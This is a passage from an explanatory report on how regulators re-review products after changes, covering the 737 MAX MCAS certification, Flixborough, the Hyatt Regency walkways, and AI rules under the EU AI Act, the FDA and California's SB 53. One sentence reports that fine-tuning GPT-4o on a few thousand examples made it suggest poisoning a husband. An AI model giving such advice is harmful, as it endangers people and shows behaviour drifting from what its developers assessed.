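A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it are no longer valid. The FAA also has to consider all relevant earlier design changes when it decides whether a change is significant, so it may notice a long series of small changes that would each pass under the nuclear rule.

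The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than outsiders do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions. According to the Transportation Department's Inspector General, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's authorised employees. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

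### How MCAS changed on the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At steep nose-up angles the engines produced extra lift, so the control column became easier to pull when it should have become harder. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

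The first version of MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres that combined a steep nose-up angle with a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In early 2016, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

This made MCAS about four times as powerful and removed a safeguard. The first version activated only at a high g-force, so a faulty angle sensor could not have triggered it in ordinary flight. A faulty sensor could trigger the new version, which read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Each time the pilots used their trim switches to undo the movement, MCAS would start again five seconds later, as long as the false reading lasted.

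In its safety assessment, Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Indonesian accident investigators found that this category did not require the detailed analysis of component failures that a higher one would have. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't have to cope with the warnings that a false reading would set off at the same time.

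Engineers should have revisited that assessment after the 2016 expansion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the safety assessments had not been consistently updated as MCAS changed. It also found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that separate groups had received information about it in fragments. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA test pilots knew about the expansion, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. According to a June 2019 New York Times investigation, FAA rules didn't require Boeing to submit a new assessment, because the expansion did not affect how the aircraft flew in the most extreme situations.

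In March 2016, the FAA staff who set training requirements agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had later learned of the system's expansion beyond those manoeuvres and deceived the FAA about it. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

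On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser but let the MAX keep flying. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

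### Why the approval process did not catch it

In the harshest official account, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had strong reasons to keep changes below the thresholds for more review and training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a greater "certification and training impact", and a recommendation to describe it as part of an existing system instead.

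The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's authorised employees knew of this, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, though the survey doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS.

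The official inquiries differed on which parts of the system were at fault. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. The Joint Authorities panel wanted to revise the changed product rule so that regulators would examine how each change affected the whole aircraft, including its crew.

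These views are compatible. Boeing would have had to assess MCAS under a new type certificate too, because it was new software, and the FAA could still have received an assessment of the weak version. But the changed product rule did let the MAX keep an older standard for crew alerts. Boeing argued that meeting the newer standard would be impractical because it would cost more than $10 billion, and the FAA accepted this. A modern alerting system might have helped the two crews work out which of many warnings mattered, though nobody knows whether it would have saved them.

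Congress addressed the missing information in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Manufacturers also had to report later changes to the system.

### How the 737 MAX returned to service

Boeing had a software fix in progress before the Ethiopian crash, but the grounding lasted 20 months, partly because reviewers found other problems. In June 2019 FAA pilots simulated a fault in a flight control computer and found that a crew could take too long to recover. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two computers would check each other. Engineers also discovered that some wires controlling the stabiliser ran too close together, so a short circuit might move the stabiliser without a command. The wiring had played no part in either crash, and a review limited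 to MCAS would not have led to changes in it.

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding order. Its airworthiness directive, which followed a period of public comment, set conditions for every aircraft:

| Part of the return | What the FAA required |
|---|---|
| Flight-control software | MCAS compares both angle sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. |
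| Cockpit displays | A warning appears when the angle sensors disagree. (Boeing had intended this to be standard, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft.) |
| Wiring | Mechanics separate the stabiliser wires. |
| Procedures | Airlines adopt revised checklists for faults such as a runaway stabiliser. |
| Checks on each aircraft | Mechanics test the angle sensors, and a crew makes a test flight without passengers. |

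Pilots also had to complete new training, including simulator sessions, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's revised training programme. Airlines had to do extra maintenance on aircraft that had been idle. The FAA stopped letting Boeing's authorised employees issue the certificates for newly built MAX aircraft and had its own inspectors examine each aircraft instead. It began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

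The European regulator conducted its own review rather than relying on the FAA's approval, and did not approve the aircraft until January 2021. It let pilots disconnect a stall warning set off by a faulty sensor, which the FAA did not allow, and it temporarily banned some precision landings. The two regulators had the same accident reports and largely the same test data, so the differences came from how each judged what a crew could handle.

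### Comparing a change with the safety analysis

In both fields, engineers compare a change with the approved safety analysis instead of relying on test results alone. On the 737 MAX, MCAS did what Boeing wanted in flight tests because the sensors were working. But an engineer who compared the 2016 version with the original assessment would have found that the 0.6-degree limit and the g-force condition no longer applied. Either difference was a reason to reconsider how dangerous a false activation would be, regardless of the test results.

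This comparison can't detect an error in the analysis of the change. Edison's engineers compared the new steam generators with San Onofre's safety report using calculations that understated how harsh the conditions inside them would be, so the generators looked acceptable. Under NEI 96-07, the operator therefore has to establish that a change is safe and effective, with design checks by people who did not produce the original design, before doing the 50.59 evaluation of whether it needs the NRC's approval.

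## How chemical plants and building sites check changed work before it is used

A US chemical plant must check nearly every change, such as running a reactor hotter or fitting a different valve, before making it, even if nobody expects the change to affect safety. Engineers call this management of change. The plant does the check itself and usually doesn't need a safety regulator's approval for the change. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required management of change since 1992 at sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas in one place.

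### The US process safety rule

OSHA's rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect a hazardous process. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a plant must have a written procedure that deals with five things before any change:

1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its effect on safety and health;
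3. revisions to the operating procedures;
4. the time period, which for a temporary change means an end date;
5. who has to authorise it.

Suppose engineers at a chemical plant want to raise a reactor's temperature from 150 °C to 160 °C. They explain why the reaction will still work, check that the relief valve can handle the higher pressure, rewrite the operators' instructions and state whether the change is a trial. They then get a signature from whoever the plant's procedure names, because the rule lets each plant decide who approves changes. Before the reactor restarts, the plant must train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose jobs the change affects.

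The plant must also update its safety information, such as its piping diagrams and temperature limits. Small changes can add up, as they can under the nuclear rule, but a team must update the hazard analysis for the whole process at least every five years.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same model qualifies, but a cheaper pump with the same flow rate doesn't if it lacks a seal that the specification requires to resist a particular acid. The exemption therefore depends on how complete the specification is. If it doesn't mention the seal, a mechanic could fit the wrong pump and honestly record it as a replacement in kind.

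The last check is the pre-startup safety review. A plant needs one for a new facility, and for any modification big enough to change its safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the reviewers must confirm that:

- the equipment matches its design specifications;
- adequate procedures for operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place;
- a modified facility has met the management-of-change requirements;
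- every operator has finished training.

The hotter reactor would need a pre-startup review because its temperature limit has changed. A reworded cleaning instruction for the reactor would still need to go through management of change, but probably wouldn't need a pre-startup review.

### Flixborough

Mundy points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that few companies had such a system in 1974. That year an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in England, two months after engineers made a temporary change to it.

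The company, Nypro, made a raw material for nylon. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before, and held cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On 27 March 1974 the fifth reactor began to leak, and the next morning a manager found a crack about six feet long. Staff had earlier improvised by using cooling water to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel and caused the crack.

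Managers and engineers met that morning and decided to remove the fifth reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. The court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), found that nobody at the meeting saw the connection as more than "a routine plumbing job". The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the openings were at different heights, workers welded three lengths of pipe into a bent shape called a dog-leg. They bolted it between two bellows, flexible joints that let hot pipework expand. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April.

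Nypro's staff had calculated whether the pipe could carry the flow, and whether a straight pipe of that kind would withstand the pressure. They did not calculate the forces on a bent pipe between two flexible joints. The pressure pushed on each end with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the ends were at different heights, the two forces tended to turn the pipe, and the bellows had to resist with a sideways force $F$:

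$$F\times\text{distance between the bellows}=38\text{ tonnes}\times\text{height difference}$$

The sideways force on the bellows, $F$, was about 2.8 tonnes, although engineers don't normally expect bellows to carry any. The manufacturer's guide stated clearly that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support. Nobody consulted the guide or the relevant British Standard, and the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe rested on scaffold poles that workers had put up to hold its weight during assembly. One engineer had sketched a proper support, but nobody built it.

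Staff tested the finished bypass for leaks at up to 9 kg/cm². A strength test under the British Standard would have used more than 11 kg/cm², and the inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and prevented the disaster.

The bypass also made the existing start-up routine dangerous. Operators sometimes let the pressure rise to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before releasing some of it. This was harmless in the original plant because the safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm². The bypass could break below that pressure, so the valves no longer protected the plant, but the operators didn't know this and carried on as before. Under OSHA's rule, engineers would have had to consider whether the change required new operating procedures.

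The bypass worked without trouble for two months. Many people looked at it in passing, and one noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure. Then, during another start-up on Saturday 1 June, the combination of pressure and temperature became more severe than any the bypass had been exposed to, though no worse than careful operators might allow. The bypass tore open, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded at 4.53 p.m. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The two months of normal operation were weak evidence of safety, much like a week without leaks in the tax assistant's staged rollout.

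The inquiry found no evidence that Nypro had knowingly put production before safety, but it found that the desire to restart had led people to overlook the engineering problem. That is a good argument for making the checks compulsory, because people in a hurry may sincerely believe that a job doesn't need any.

Nypro also had no one who could have recognised the problem. Its works engineer had left early in the year, and the man coordinating the department in the meantime had trained as an electrical engineer. The senior managers were chemical engineers. OSHA's rule doesn't list staff changes among those a plant must manage, although the agency has since interpreted it to cover some of them.

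The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. It also recommended that a competent person inspect and test any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification, before the system returned to use. With these measures in place, the inquiry thought such a combination of errors was "very unlikely ever to be repeated". The exact combination may not recur, but seven years later a similar failure to check a changed connection killed four times as many people in Kansas City.

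### Change orders and amended drawings

When a building is changed during construction, the owner and the contractor have to agree on the work and its price, and someone qualified has to establish that the altered building will be safe.

A change order amends the construction contract. The owner, the architect or the contractor can ask for a change, and the contractor normally prices it. All three must agree to the order under the American Institute of Architects' standard terms, *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017). The signed order records what will change and any effect on the price or the completion date.

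Sometimes changed work has to start before its price is agreed. AIA Contract Documents gives the example of a crew that starts digging foundations and finds an abandoned utility line. The architect can then prepare a construction change directive for the owner and architect to approve. The contractor proceeds at once and settles the price later. The architect can also order minor changes without the full procedure.

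None of these documents shows that the altered structure will stand up. The structural engineer does not have to sign a change order, and the architect's signature does not mean that anyone has done the structural calculations. Price is also a poor guide to danger. Moving a bolt, for example, might weaken a beam but cost nothing. AIA Contract Documents' *The Fundamentals of Change Orders in Construction* explains that a change order can leave both the price and the schedule the same.

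The structural engineer therefore has to check the change and revise the drawings. If the work will differ from the drawings the city approved, the builder normally has to submit amended ones to the building official. Inspectors compare the finished work with the approved drawings, and most US cities don't let anyone occupy a new building until the official has issued a certificate of occupancy. The owner and contractor can't waive these steps by agreeing on a price, because building codes protect people who never signed the contract, such as hotel guests.

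A structural change can also enter a project without a change order. Before making steel parts, a fabricator produces its own detailed shop drawings, and the contractor, engineer and architect review them. A change to the Kansas City hotel appeared in such drawings.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel, the second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. The city had approved drawings in which long steel rods ran from the roof, through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway, and down to the beams of the second-floor walkway. A nut and washer under each beam would hold it up, so each nut would carry the weight of only one walkway.

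In early 1979 the fabricator's shop drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The second-floor walkway now hung from the fourth-floor beams instead of from the roof rods. The roof rods carried the same total weight as before, but their connections to the fourth-floor beams had to support both walkways instead of one.

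The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) worked out the loads. One span of walkway weighed about 16,500 pounds on paper, and under the building code it had to carry another 24,100 pounds of people, a total of 40,600. Each beam held up half of the span on either side of it, which adds up to one whole span, and shared that load between two rods. The load on each connection between a beam and a rod was therefore

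$$\frac{16{,}500+24{,}100}{2}=20{,}300\text{ pounds}$$

With continuous rods, each fourth-floor connection would have carried only this load. With two rods, it also carried the load from the walkway below:

$$20{,}300+20{,}300=40{,}600\text{ pounds}$$

The Bureau's more exact figure is 40,700. Under the code, a connection should also have been at least 1.67 times as strong as its design load. The Bureau built copies of the connections and loaded them until they failed, which gave the following comparison:

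| Fourth-floor connection | Approved design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated average strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Share of expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The approved design was therefore already too weak to meet the code, and the change made it much weaker. On the evening of 17 July 1981, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21,400 pounds, of which 18,900 was the walkways' own weight. Its strength was probably between 16,300 and 20,200 pounds. At most about 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. The collapse killed 113 people and injured 186, many of them on the atrium floor below. The Bureau concluded that the connections in the approved design would still have held that evening's crowd.

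The shop drawings with the two rods carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, but the stamps were not reliable evidence that all three had checked the change. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, a 1988 appeal, the court upheld findings that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, had failed to review the shop drawings and had assured the architects that the double-rod connection was safe without doing the tests or calculations needed to find out. Jack Gillum, whose professional seal was on the structural drawings, was responsible for Duncan's failures and had not reviewed the shop drawings himself.

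The engineers and the fabricator later disagreed about what was said in their telephone calls about the change, according to a timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. A written request with a calculation attached would have shown who had asked for what and whether anyone had done the calculation. After a 27-day hearing, a tribunal issued 442 pages of findings and held Duncan, Gillum and their firm grossly negligent, and all three lost their licences, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*.

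An engineer could see from the simple addition above that the load had doubled. Finding the connection's strength was harder, because the design was not in the standard steel manual and nobody had tested it. But an engineer who tried would have discovered that the approved design had no reliable strength figure either. Rechecking a change can expose a mistake in the original approval.

Adding gypsum board to the walkways may also have needed a new calculation, as the change to the rods did. The project team agreed to add the board for fire protection in April 1978, five days after the date on a set of structural drawings. The board made up about 13% of a typical span's finished weight. The Bureau could not tell whether anyone had altered the structural details to allow for it.

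### Does change control work?

Flixborough and the Hyatt Regency show what can happen when nobody checks a change properly, but they don't show how well formal procedures work at companies that have them. Accident investigations can't fully show this either, because a bad change that engineers reject before it is made rarely leads to a public report.

BP's refinery in Texas City had both of the checks that Nypro lacked, but people went ahead without completing them. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people in and around contractors' trailers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that contractors had moved into one trailer before the refinery finished the safety actions its own change review required. Staff had also restarted the unit without the pre-startup safety review that the refinery's procedures called for.

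Strict change control may encourage people to call changes routine, which is a common objection to it. A maintenance team that records a different valve as a replacement in kind avoids the technical justification, the extra training and perhaps several days of waiting. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting about MCAS record a similar motive. But Nypro's managers had no burdensome procedure to avoid, and they still thought the bypass was routine because none of them understood the forces on it. Simpler paperwork would make people less tempted to mislabel changes, but it wouldn't help those who don't recognise a dangerous one.

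A plant can reduce both problems by using a short form for simple changes and having someone other than the person who wants the change decide which form applies. That person should have the right expertise. The plant can also check jobs that bypassed the procedure. OSHA's rule requires a compliance audit at least every three years, and the auditors could compare the new parts in a random sample of jobs recorded as replacements in kind with their design specifications. If 5% of those jobs were mislabelled, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job.

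## What current AI rules say about changes after approval

AI rules cover far fewer changes than the US rule for chemical plants, partly because most AI systems never needed official approval, so they have none to renew. For example, the EU's AI Act does not list tax advice as a high-risk use, so the accountancy firm can rewrite its tax assistant's system prompt or fine-tune the model on a partner's letters without a new assessment under the Act. If the firm began using the assistant to rank job applicants, the system would be high-risk and the firm would have much stricter duties.

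### The EU test for high-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AI in certain products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, is also high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

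Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification", the kind of change that makes a new assessment compulsory. A provider can apply the definition as three questions about a change made after the system went on sale:

1. Did the initial conformity assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements?
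3. Does it alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed?

If the answer to the second or third question is yes, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, but the provider does not have to redo all the earlier work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Those aspects are harder to identify in an AI system, since fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on another.

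The definition covers any change to the system, so an edit to a prompt, a tool or a filter can count, as can new weights. But the Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23) covers a change by which compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, refers to one that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A provider that follows the recital would reassess whenever a change could harm compliance, while one that follows the article could wait for evidence of harm, which a small regression suite might never find. The articles are binding and recitals only help to interpret them, so providers can argue for the article's less demanding test.

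Recital 128 also makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Most language models do not learn this way, because their weights stay fixed until a developer replaces them. However, the first question above excludes all foreseen changes, so the provider of a recruitment tool could arguably plan for a yearly change of model too. CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad plan saves later work, but a provider that writes only "we may replace the model" has not identified a model to assess.

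### CERRE's hard cases

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then changes it:

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| Ranks existing staff for promotion, using attendance data and a new video-analysis feature | Probably, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
| Ranks applicants for every job the company advertises | Unclear: the use is still recruitment, but it affects more people |
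| Retrains on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear: this is routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjusts scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu | Unclear: the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
| Receives a new underlying model from the vendor, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

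If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider of a new high-risk system and must do the assessment. The original vendor normally has to provide information and technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about any changes, so the vendor may keep monitoring the system as if it were unchanged.

Another of CERRE's examples shows how changing one system can do harm in another that nobody touched. A hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's surgical risk, a second that takes the score into account when suggesting anaesthetic doses, and a third that uses it to set the sensitivity of ward alarms. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not substantial. But a "high-risk" score now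 means something slightly different, and the other two programs may be receiving inputs outside the range their makers tested. The Act's test applies to one system at a time, and it is unclear who has to reassess the combination.

General-purpose assistants are harder still, because they usually have no conformity assessment to compare a change against. Suppose the accountancy firm gives all its staff a chatbot, and people in the personnel department use it first to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. At some point the firm may have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without deciding to. If the chatbot's supplier then adds tools and planning, the assistant might start comparing candidates as a step in a larger task. CERRE considers the Act badly suited to this case, because the Act's test assumes that somebody chose the new purpose.

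In a staged rollout, a provider that shows an updated high-risk system to 5% of users might be testing it or might already have deployed it. If it has deployed a substantial modification, the new assessment should have come first. If it is still testing, the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act permits real-world tests under rules that require a written plan, registration and the consent of the people involved.

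CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the test, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Leaving out routine updates suits such companies, but the paper's account of where the law is unclear doesn't depend on that preference. The paper also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a larger change.

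### Later dates and missing guidance

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk requirements for as long as it can describe each update as insignificant. The vendor makes the first judgement about whether an update is significant, and it benefits from deciding that it isn't. Boeing also made the first judgement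 about MCAS, and had a similar incentive to present it as part of an existing system.

*Article 96* of the amended Act requires the Commission to explain the test for substantial modification in guidelines. It sets no deadline for these, although guidelines on how the Act fits with product law are due by 1 August 2027. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on high-risk systems during the year. The Commission's list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes a document on substantial modification, but no final version appears to exist as of December 2026. On 20 November, Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not yet adopted its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, after a consultation that closed in July.

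The technical standards are late as well. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Providers will find it hard to judge whether a change affects compliance until they know in detail what compliance requires.

The nearest usable model comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. The Commission has published guidance on applying it. Under the draft guidance, as CERRE describes it, the manufacturer asks whether a software update opens a new route of attack, makes new attacks possible, or alters the likelihood or impact of a known risk. These questions would need rewriting for bias or accuracy, but the method of comparing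 the update with the original risk assessment resembles the nuclear one.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and update that assessment if relevant elements change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

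### The one-third guideline for general-purpose models

Different duties have applied since August 2025 to companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's own changes after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that fine-tunes its model ten times still has one model and must keep that model's documents up to date.

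If another company modifies the model, it may become the provider of a new one. CERRE summarises the principle as applying when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market). Since that is hard to measure, the guidelines use computation as an indication. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

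The accountancy firm's 6,000 letters show how high this threshold is. A common estimate of training computation is

$$\text{operations}\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

Say the firm fine-tunes an open model that has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations, so the threshold, which is a third of that, is $2.1\times10^{24}$. If the letters average 500 tokens and the firm trains on them three times, it processes 9 million tokens and uses about $3.8\times10^{18}$ operations. It would have to do over 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

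Training GPT-4o on about the same number of examples was enough to make it suggest poisoning a husband. Computation is therefore a very poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. It works better for deciding who should take on a model developer's duties, which include a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It would make little sense to impose all of these on an accountancy firm for training a model on 6,000 letters. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. The guideline can't serve as a trigger for re-review, partly because a change to a prompt, a tool or a setting uses no training computation.

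### When the Code of Practice requires a new model report

For the most capable models, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes much closer to a re-review rule. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

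The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
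- evidence that the earlier tests were less valid than they seemed.

A developer making the change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Each updated report comes with a changelog.

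This rule follows the logic of the nuclear and aviation rules, because the developer compares the change with the reasoning behind the earlier decision. It covers changes to tools and reasoning effort as well as weights. It also covers changes in the world, such as an attack on a similar model, which a test limited to edits to the system would miss.

Its main weakness is that the developer decides whether the explanation still holds. Uuk summarises an open letter that asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties rest on self-declaration. The letter's supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Checking is also hard in practice, because outsiders can't match the models that companies serve to their published evaluations. The Commission does have powers it can use. After safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it asked both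 companies how they had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving AI changes in advance. Normally the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A manufacturer that retrains a diagnostic model every few months might have to apply each time. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

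In its guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for three parts. The table applies them to a program that monitors patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The FDA used a similar hypothetical program in a 2019 discussion paper, but the details here are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
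|---|---|
| Description of modifications | We will retrain the model on recordings from new hospitals to reduce false alarms. |
| Modification protocol | We will keep test patients out of the training data. We will release a new version only if it raises fewer false alarms and detects instability no more than one percentage point less often in any age group. We will tell hospitals what changed and monitor the results. |
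| Impact assessment | Nurses should respond faster with fewer false alarms, but the program might miss rare kinds of deterioration. Separate tests on those patients limit this risk. |

The manufacturer has to write the modification protocol before it knows the test results. The protocol covers how the company collects data, retrains the model, tests it and delivers the update. A version that fails the test can't be released under the plan. Lowering the pass mark afterwards would change the plan, which generally requires a new application.

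Suppose retraining lets the program predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The FDA treated such a claim as outside the plan in its 2019 paper, because the manufacturer had planned only for fewer false alarms and doctors would respond differently to a warning about the future than to an alarm about the present. Any change to the intended use falls outside a plan, as does any type of modification the plan doesn't describe. The guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to improve the model would not be enough.

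The US plan and the EU exception look alike, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. For most Annex III systems in Europe, the provider would both write the plan and approve it. (Medical devices in the EU are different, because an outside body assesses most of those that count as high-risk.)

By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, but only a small minority had an authorised change plan. This low uptake is weak evidence about how useful the plans are, because most of the devices are older than the final guidance and many manufacturers may not want to retrain their models.

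The plans fit best when the manufacturer controls the model. A company that built its device on another firm's language model could not describe how the supplier would collect data or retrain the model. It could plan to move from one snapshot to the next if the new one passed its tests, but it could not use an alias, because the supplier might change the model behind the alias before anyone had tested the new version.

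### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with $8\times10^{25}$ operations and later fine-tuned with another $3\times10^{25}$ is covered.

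A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage.

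SB 53 lets large developers decide what "substantially modified" means. Each one must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company's definition can therefore become binding, but the company can make it narrow. The law does not state whether new tools or a new system prompt can count as modifying the model.

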